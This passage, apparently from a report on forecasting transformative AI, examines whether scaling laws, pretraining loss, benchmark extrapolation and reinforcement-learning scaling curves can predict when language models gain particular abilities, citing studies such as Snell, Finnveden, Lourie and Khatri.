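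As in the Direct Approach, a small error in the threshold greatly changes the estimate of the compute required. With the printed constants of the 2022 law, going 0.1 nats below Chinchilla's loss takes about 30 times the compute, and going 0.2 nats below takes about 50,000 times. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, those two thresholds are one and four years away. At 0.3 orders a year, they are five and sixteen years away. The scaling law gives the compute needed for either threshold but no reason to prefer one of them.

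### Attempts to predict a jump

Snell and colleagues used models that still perform at chance on a task to predict the loss at which models will do better than chance without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the task, and found that the fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they trained on, the higher the loss at which improvement began. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

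They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve using only versions of the smallest model, then compared the prediction with the results from the larger two. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the actual point. They then left out the later versions of the smallest model to see how early the method would still have worked.

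| Benchmark | How much further ahead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, 4.3 times the compute gives about eleven months of warning and 1.9 times gives about five. This is useful to a developer planning its next model, and it shows that emergence can sometimes be predicted. But the forecasts of transformative AI discussed so far extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall far short of the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4's coding scores, where the smaller models already scored above chance.

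The tolerance of 0.1 nats would also be much harder to accept at lower losses, given the thirtyfold difference in compute calculated above. The method needs training examples for the ability in question, which researchers have for exams and word problems but not for running a research programme. Snell and colleagues note that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

They made one prediction about an ability that no model in Meta's LLaMA 2 series had yet shown. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't test this because no LLaMA 2 model is that large.

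Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to predict when a model will acquire induction during a single training run. Induction is the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random starting point. Induction appeared suddenly in all of them, after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps.

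Before a model can do induction, part of its network has to learn to attend to the previous token. Howe measured when this precursor formed and used it to predict when induction would follow. The predictions ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when induction appeared, with a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well. Its threshold was chosen with hindsight to favor it, yet its median warning was only 50 steps, when induction was already appearing.

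In a second artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Combining the precursor with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. The 975-step warning also changed with the learning rate and the amount of text per step, so Howe replaced it with a ratio. Induction appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor forms, and this held in five runs at a new learning rate.

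In a single-author preprint, Howe studied one ability in very small models and explicitly did not claim that the results apply to frontier systems. Researchers already knew the precursor of induction from earlier work, but they don't know one for most abilities that matter. Howe could also measure false alarms by training models in which induction was impossible, whereas a frontier developer usually has a single run and nothing to compare it with. Even a reliable alarm would only indicate when an ability will appear during a run already under way, not how large a future model must be to automate science.

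## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Task scores are easier to forecast once models do better than chance, because researchers then have a rising curve to extend. Many have gone by way of the loss, in two stages:

1. From compute to loss. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a scaling law to their losses. Some use the average loss on a body of text. Others use the loss on the correct answers to the test itself.
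2. From loss to score. They pair each model's loss with its test score and fit a second curve, usually an exponential or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

To predict a larger model's score, they put its compute into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second.

The second stage can turn a small error in the loss into a large error in the score. Suppose the fitted sigmoid is

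score = 1 / (1 + e^(8(ℓ − 1)))

where ℓ is the loss on the correct answers, in nats, and the score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result. A model with a predicted loss of 1.00 should score 50%. If its loss turns out to be 1.05, it will score only 40%. Near the top of the curve, the same error of 0.05 nats costs about two points, and near the bottom about one. The forecast is therefore least accurate where the score is changing fastest.

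### An early attempt

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used this approach to estimate how much more compute a model like GPT-3 would need to score nearly perfectly on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The small ones had seen far more text than was efficient for their size, so a plot of scores against model size would have understated the benefit of scaling. Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead, assuming that models with the same loss do about equally well however they reached it.

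He rescaled the scores so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant his estimate of the best possible result, then averaged them over 11 categories of test. Most categories had improved at similar rates. Arithmetic and unscrambling letters had stayed flat and then risen quickly. ANLI, a set of questions that people had written to fool language models, had barely begun to improve. He extended the trends with straight lines and sigmoids, and converted losses into compute with the 2020 scaling law. He warned that the steep part of a sigmoid is hard to locate in noisy data without many points beyond it.

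Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices, and that five or six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough. He thought a model with such scores could easily be adapted to many specific tasks in customer service and research assistance, but would probably not automate most human economic activity.

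Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, provided the first check. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden found that its average score was right on the trend. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and below it on factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. He gave the average little weight because the choice to count every category equally was arbitrary. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he inferred it from PaLM's size and training data. Two years of better algorithms should also have lifted PaLM above the trend, so its average looked more like underperformance.

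The Chinchilla scaling law had also just undermined Finnveden's conversion from loss to compute. In the discussion under the 2022 post, he wrote that the new law should bring benchmark forecasts forward, since it describes how to get better performance from the same compute. But it pushed back forecasts from Cotra's biological anchors model, which starts from the number of parameters and works out the training they need. One recalculation of that model raised its median compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Finnveden could not easily say how far the benchmark forecasts should move, because loss values under the old and new scaling laws were not comparable.

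Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 to the comparison in 2023, when some of the tests had little room left for improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, 87.5% on the pronoun test WinoGrande, and 80.9 out of 100 on DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic. Epoch AI's tentative cost estimate implies that GPT-4 used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 75 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden had written that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough for near-perfect scores. GPT-4 came close to a perfect score on HellaSwag but not on the other two tests. However, his forecast was for the average over all categories, and better algorithms account for some of GPT-4's lead.

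### Averages over many tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, ran a more controlled test. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large text collections. The average error rate over a group of tasks was related to the loss, L, by

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. At very high loss, the last term vanishes and the error is ε. As the loss falls, the last term grows and the error shrinks.

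They combined this curve with a scaling law for loss to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point. The models used for the fit took about a twentieth of its training compute. Loss was easier to predict than error, because the fit needed only a tenth as much compute and they could extrapolate from it to a model trained with 300 times the compute used for that fit.

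The accuracy of the error prediction depends heavily on the choice of tasks. From a set of 46, Gadre and colleagues kept 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. That excludes any ability that appears only in larger models. Averaging also hides mistakes on individual tasks. If the 17 predictions were typically off by four points each, in independent directions, their average would typically be off by about one. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that individual tasks can be hard to predict, and a forecaster can't use the average to tell when models will acquire a particular ability.

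### Predicting a single test

OpenAI did predict results on one test, and over a much longer distance. HumanEval is a set of problems that each ask for a short Python program, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the formula

−mean(ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute, and α and k are constants. The formula goes straight from compute to the score, without a loss stage. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training.

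OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It does not give figures for the size of the errors.

The method also requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The average of the logarithms also differs from the share of problems that a model solves. Suppose a model passes half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. It has the same average as a model that passes every problem 9.5% of the time, but its overall pass rate is 45.5%. A correct prediction of this average therefore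 doesn't show how many problems the model solves reliably.

Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores in two stages. It related training compute to the loss on the correct answers of multiple-choice tests, then used a sigmoid to turn that loss into accuracy (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of small models and extrapolated the trend to a large one, again using the probability of the correct answer as the intermediate step. They got strong fits on tests that rank a fixed set of options by the probability the model assigns to each. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it's much less obvious which loss to use when the model has to write its own answer, such as a program.

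### When the trend breaks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen 17. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the 46 (39%). On the other 28, scores jumped, fluctuated, changed direction, got worse or showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues count a sudden improvement as irregular because it's hard to extrapolate, even though the model has clearly got better, so the 39% doesn't mean that models fail to improve on most tasks. The largest model in the data had only 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the tasks with flat scores may have been too hard for all the models. But a forecaster working from today's models also can't tell whether a flat score will rise later.

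Small changes in the set-up, such as which text is used to measure loss, can also alter a trend. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure all the losses on one common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the common text reversed which group seemed better.

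They also looked at ten tasks that two research projects both used, and showed three on which the trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose cleanly in one project but went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

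Lourie and colleagues say their results apply to current practice, and that better measurement and fitting methods might remove some of the difficulty. Their evidence comes from two projects, which may share biases. But it still shows that a good fit on one test or in one set-up doesn't justify assuming a good fit elsewhere.

### The role of the wrong answers

Part of the irregularity comes from the wrong options on multiple-choice tests, an effect Schaeffer and colleagues measured. The scoring software divides the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of all the options, and marks the question right if the resulting share is larger than any other option's.

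The table shows how this could work for three models of increasing size on one four-option question. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probability of strongest wrong answer | Probability of other two, combined | Correct answer's share | Marked right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 50% | Yes |
| Medium | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 40% | No |
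| Large | 4.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 50% | Yes |

The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats each time, but the medium model gets the question wrong. The two-stage method can't predict this, because it assumes that each level of loss corresponds to one level of accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that, across benchmarks and model families, comparing the answer options weakened the relationship between scores and compute, and choosing a single answer weakened it further. They suggest that researchers might be able to fit scaling laws for the wrong answers too, which would improve predictions.

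Many of these fluctuations cancel out over a whole test. In the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained, curves based on loss, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score each explained more than 95% of the variation in a benchmark's accuracy. So the weak relationship on individual questions doesn't by itself rule out a good forecast of the overall score.

### Going straight from compute to the score

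Krajewski and colleagues, who did this work at Apple, argue that forecasters can skip the loss altogether. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the results on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They first rescaled multiple-choice scores to remove the effect of guessing, so that 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. Then they fitted

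−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the rescaled score, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For this fit, they kept the number of training tokens per parameter at 20.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve. If α were 0.25, for example, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise a model's score from 2% to 11%, 29%, 50%, 68% and 80%. Scores can therefore rise slowly and then rapidly without a change in the underlying trend.

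Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. They also compared it with two-stage methods on the same models.

| Method | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Direct, with the formula above | 2.0% |
| Direct, with a more flexible formula | 2.7% |
| Two stages, with a sigmoid | 6.4% |
| Two stages, with a straight line | 6.7% |

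They attribute the difference to compounding errors, since the second stage amplifies any mistake in the first. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, because a breakdown by benchmark in the same paper gives the simple direct formula an average error of 4.7%, much closer to the two-stage results. Its error ranges from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a coding test.

The paper only partly answers Lourie and colleagues. It shows that scores on twelve popular benchmarks can follow a predictable curve when one team controls the whole set-up. But the fits leave out any run that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. According to the paper, extrapolation also becomes reliable only above a level of compute that differs from task to task. The largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok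 4. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on code and mathematics, so the curves also depend on the training text.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a formula for coding tests that includes the number of attempts a model gets at each problem. Its predictions for larger models and more attempts were off by 7.9% on average. A forecast of what a model can do therefore needs an assumption about how much compute people will use to run it, as well as to train it.

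If direct fits do extrapolate better, these forecasts depend less on loss than the two-stage method implies. The forecaster is then relying on the benchmark's past trend, and the smoothness of the loss curve is no longer the reason to trust the result.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

Most of these studies cover models straight after pretraining, but people mostly use models that have also had post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid curve relating score to pretraining compute, which 98% of models should fall below. The curve estimates the score a developer can achieve with good post-training. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions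 and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

The team then fitted boundaries to the models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient, because a boundary set much too high would still pass with 100% of models below it. A second measure, which also accounts for how far models are from the boundary, was stable on the same four benchmarks.

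The boundary for mathematics kept rising. In a related fit, the best mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may come from training newer models of the same size with more compute. Even so, a forecaster who treated the early mathematics boundary as a fixed limit for models of that size would have greatly underestimated later scores.

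Zhang and colleagues build on what Ruan and colleagues (2024) called observational scaling, which uses models that many developers have already trained instead of a controlled series. In such studies, a few underlying factors explain most of the differences between models across benchmarks. In the data Zhang and colleagues used, three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only one clearly rose with pretraining compute. A forecast based on compute would therefore miss progress that depends on the other two.

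### Tasks without a curve

All these methods need models that can already do some of the task. The table compares how far ahead each method predicted and what it required first. The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Study | Predicted | Increase in compute | Condition for inclusion | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average over 17 tasks | About 20 times | A small model is 10 points above chance | 1.9 |
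| OpenAI | Pass rates on coding problems | At least 1,000 times | Every model solves every problem at least once | 4.3 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | Runs are 5 points above chance | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Best scores on 6 benchmarks | None | Many models have scores | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that the periods had in common, to avoid extrapolating. A developer can use their boundaries to estimate what to expect from a compute budget that others have already used, but the tests over time did not cover larger budgets.

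The distance of the extrapolation alone isn't the main obstacle to using these methods for transformative AI. With the corrected scaling law and the median slowdown factor, the Direct Approach put the requirement for a paper-length text at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is about 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, a smaller factor than the 1,000 over which OpenAI predicted coding scores. With the original constants, the requirement is about 40,000 times the Grok 4 estimate, well beyond anything in the table.

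The greater problem is that, if transformative AI hasn't arrived, no model has yet shown the ability that would make AI transformative. All models score zero on it and, as with emergent abilities, flat scores don't show at what loss improvement will begin. A two-stage forecast that uses the loss on correct answers also requires an answer key, and nobody has one for a research programme that would remake the economy.

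A forecaster could divide such an ability into parts that models can already do to some extent, such as writing code or answering questions about papers, and extrapolate each part. But she would then have to judge which parts are needed, how good a model has to be at each, and whether it could combine them over months of work, none of which can be read off the fitted curves.

Finnveden faced this problem in 2020. He doubted that near-perfect benchmark scores would be much direct evidence about long-term planning or original science, so he used Cotra's model to connect his extrapolation to transformative AI. Cotra's model assumes that a network needs about as many parameters for long tasks as for short ones, and that only the amount of training differs. On that assumption, the benchmark trends give a rough estimate of how large a transformative model would have to be. The compute needed to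 train it still depends on how long it must work before anyone can tell whether it is doing well, which the benchmarks don't measure.

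## Why equal loss does not guarantee equal ability

Any forecast that predicts ability from loss assumes that two models with the same loss have about the same abilities. Du and colleagues found that this held for the models they trained, but those models shared the same mixture of text, architecture and tokenizer, all of which developers can change from one model to the next.

### With the training text held fixed

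Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which of these changes matter. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. For each one, they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. The two losses followed a formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024 after studying a single architecture:

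L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on the general text, and L_y is the loss on the benchmark answers. E_x and E_y are the lowest values these losses can reach for models trained on a particular body of text, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The team then changed one thing at a time and retrained the models from scratch. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text very differently, barely moved the curve. Changing the model's size, the amount of text it could process at once or the optimiser settings had little or no effect. A new tokenizer usually made little difference, although some models trained by another group fell clearly off the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models' first and last layers share parameters differently, but did not test it.

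In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. Under this correspondence, models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity, even if nobody can predict those capabilities. They assume it holds and use it to justify choosing between model designs on loss alone. They also say that research on improving the data probably needs different techniques.

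The evidence for the correspondence is limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not how often the models answered correctly. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet the formula fitted the loss on that benchmark as well as on the others. A forecaster could therefore predict a model's loss on a benchmark accurately and still not know whether the model will do well on it.

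### When the training text changes

Models trained on C4, The Pile and FineWeb-Edu, three large text collections, followed substantially different curves even when they shared an architecture and tokenizer. Removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted its curve slightly.

Suppose researchers measure loss, in nats per token, on a text that is 95% prose and 5% code.

| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on code | Average loss |
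|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on more code | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.96 |
| B, trained on more prose | 1.98 | 1.58 | 1.96 |

The two models have the same average loss, but model A's loss on code is 0.38 nats per token lower than model B's. Over 20 tokens of a program, that makes the true continuation about 2,000 times as probable under model A as under model B.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in real models. They trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench. The paper points out that developers may keep adjusting the mixture during pretraining, and that refitting a benchmark forecast for each mixture would mean training a new set of small models.

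Developers presumably change their training data to improve the abilities they care about. If so, newer models should tend to be more capable at a given loss than a curve fitted to older models would predict. Loss on general text may even rise when a developer replaces some of the web pages in that data with mathematics.

Comparing losses across developers is harder still, because a token in one model may cover more text than a token in another. Suppose two models have a loss of 2.0 nats per token, but one tokenizer averages 4 bytes of text per token and the other 4.5. The losses are then 0.72 and 0.64 bits per byte, so the second model predicts the text better. Measuring loss in bits per byte, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, corrects for this, but researchers still have to measure every model on the same text.

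### Which tokens matter

Average loss gives every token the same weight, although only a few tokens may determine whether an argument is right. Ge and colleagues tried to find those tokens automatically. They collected 550 examples from benchmark data and had a small language model assign each token a weight. They adjusted the weights so that the weighted loss predicted the benchmark scores of a range of open models as closely as possible. The resulting list of weights is the capability salience vector.

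They fitted the weights mainly on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, including 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models. The table gives the typical error in the predicted score, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Correct answers only | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 15 | 18 | 4 |
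| BBH (reasoning) | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 27 | 31 | 8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 16 | 19 | 6 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 16 | 19 | 6 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 6 | 18 | 7 |

With equal weights, the forecasts were too inaccurate to be of much use on five of the six benchmarks. HellaSwag was the exception, perhaps because choosing a plausible ending is close to what pretraining teaches. On BBH, the method gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by reasoning from the context. In one example, the text tracks who holds which coloured ball after a series of swaps.

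The learned weights show that token losses contain information about ability that their average does not. But Ge and colleagues needed the benchmark scores of dozens of models to find the weights, so nobody can fit weights this way for an ability that no model has yet shown. The losses on correct answers did worst of all, even though Meta had used them to forecast Llama 3's scores. Ge and colleagues think this measure is sensitive to differences in training data, which would matter less within one developer's models.

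### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have relied more on methods that can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. This rewards correct answers whether or not the text resembles human writing.

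SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. If the claim is true, a forecast based only on pretraining loss would have predicted no progress across those releases.

Reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in early 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

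*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, says that mid-training and post-training have begun to match and overtake general pretraining as the most compute-intensive stages. The report gives no figures, and mid-training can include more next-token prediction on selected text, so reinforcement learning's share of compute is unclear.

The share of compute used for reinforcement learning also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, if a developer divides its GPU-hours equally between the two, only a third of its FLOP goes to reinforcement learning.

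A model can also do better without further training if it has more computing power at run time, to reason for longer or make more attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on a planning task called BoxNet. The model solved 3.8% of problems on average with one attempt, but 34% when one success in 1,024 attempts was enough. Its loss is the same in both cases because the model hasn't changed. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures rose to 9.9% and 51%.

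Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one. They also help less than the average success rate suggests. If the model had a 3.8% chance of solving each BoxNet problem on every attempt, it would almost certainly solve them all within 1,024 attempts. It solved only a third, so its chance on most of the unsolved problems must have been far lower.

### How far reinforcement learning scales predictably

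Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of problems solved, R, with a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, the recommended method had a B of about 2. With that value, the model makes 20% of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a fairly small range of compute, after which the curve flattens.

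The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In the longest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These forecasts are good, but they extend the compute only two- to threefold, while OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss extended it 10,000-fold.

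The ceiling also depends on details of the method. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the same method differed by only about two points. Allowing longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose model has levelled off may therefore be able to restart progress by changing the method or the model, and the old curve can't predict that improvement.

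Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, a separate mathematics competition, also rose steadily. But in runs that used small batches of problems for each update, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. The researchers left largely open how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

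Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Training only on the same mathematics problems moved the scores of Qwen and Gemma, a Google model, in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

They also found that the sigmoid and a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis fitted the early results almost equally well. Later, the run trained on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicts. The line must eventually fail because no score can exceed 100%, but the early data don't show when.

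There is less evidence about how reinforcement learning compares with run-time compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more run-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The article agrees with much of his argument but calls the data on reinforcement learning thin.

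### What pretraining still decides

Defenders of loss-based forecasts can reply that reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model and achieves more when that model is better. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides the best evidence for this. Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, trained them on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model got credit for a puzzle only if every move was right.

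Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute they compared and 0.99 at the highest. Pretraining loss was in fact a better guide to scores after extensive reinforcement learning than to scores before it. They summarise the results as

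R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here f(L) is the score that a model with pretraining loss L reaches when its reinforcement learning compute, C_RL, equals a reference amount, C_ref. The second term adds g points for each tenfold increase in C_RL above C_ref. The gain g is larger for models with more parameters, N, and especially for those trained on more tokens, T.

Fourteen checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess, though the models are still tiny by current standards. Each set of models also learned from one kind of data, so the results extend the link between loss and ability to models that have had reinforcement learning, but they don't show that it holds across different kinds of data. Under the formula, two models with equal loss will differ in ability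 if one has had more reinforcement learning, so loss alone isn't enough to predict ability.

The training method gives another reason to expect pretraining to matter. Khatri and colleagues explain that the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because the method relies on differences between attempts. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of getting at least one right. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, that chance is 1.6%.

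*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports the extreme case. Two versions of one model started with no measurable chance of producing a required sequence, and they never produced it during training. A third version, first trained on suitable examples, started with a 43% chance, so it had successes to learn from.

Reinforcement learning can still bring out abilities that are rare in the original model. Shen and colleagues found that, on hard chess puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred. In the larger chess models, it raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt but hardly changed the share solved within 16 attempts. More pretraining often did more to raise the share solved within 16.

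Researchers disagree about how developers should divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning as budgets grow. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best share rises and then falls, with pretraining always taking the largest part. Neither result comes from models near the size of those companies now sell.

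### Which way the date moves

A forecast based only on pretraining loss leaves out better-chosen data, reinforcement learning and run-time compute, all of which can make a model more capable than others with the same loss. If the forecaster set the required loss by studying models that had only been pretrained, the forecast date will tend to be too late.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the reasoning methods of 2024 cut the pretraining compute developers needed by nine tenths, or one order of magnitude, which gives some idea of the size of this error. That saving brings the date forward by ten months if effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and by more than three years if it grows by 0.3.

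A forecaster who enters the whole training budget into the pretraining law makes a smaller error in the opposite direction. If half of the budget now goes to later stages, this overestimates pretraining compute by a factor of two, which makes the forecast too early by three months at the faster growth rate and by a year at the slower one.

The extra progress from reinforcement learning may also slow down. Raising reinforcement learning compute from 3.75% of pretraining compute to an equal amount is a 27-fold increase that developers can make only once. After that, it can grow faster than the total compute budget only if pretraining's share shrinks. Extrapolating the gains of 2024 and 2025 at the same rate could therefore put the date of transformative AI too early.

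Run-time compute may delay the economic effects, because users pay for it every time they use the model, but the delay could be short. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. If prices fell tenfold a year, then in two years a task that needs a hundred times the usual run-time compute would cost what an ordinary task costs today.

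The case for an earlier date is strongest for mathematics, programming and other work that software can check. It is weaker for running a research programme, where success may take months to judge. Genewein and colleagues also describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods won't reach human-level AI without further advances, such as the ability to keep learning after training. If transformative AI needs such an advance, a model could reach the required loss without being transformative, and the forecast date would be too early.

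## Task-length trends as a replacement for loss

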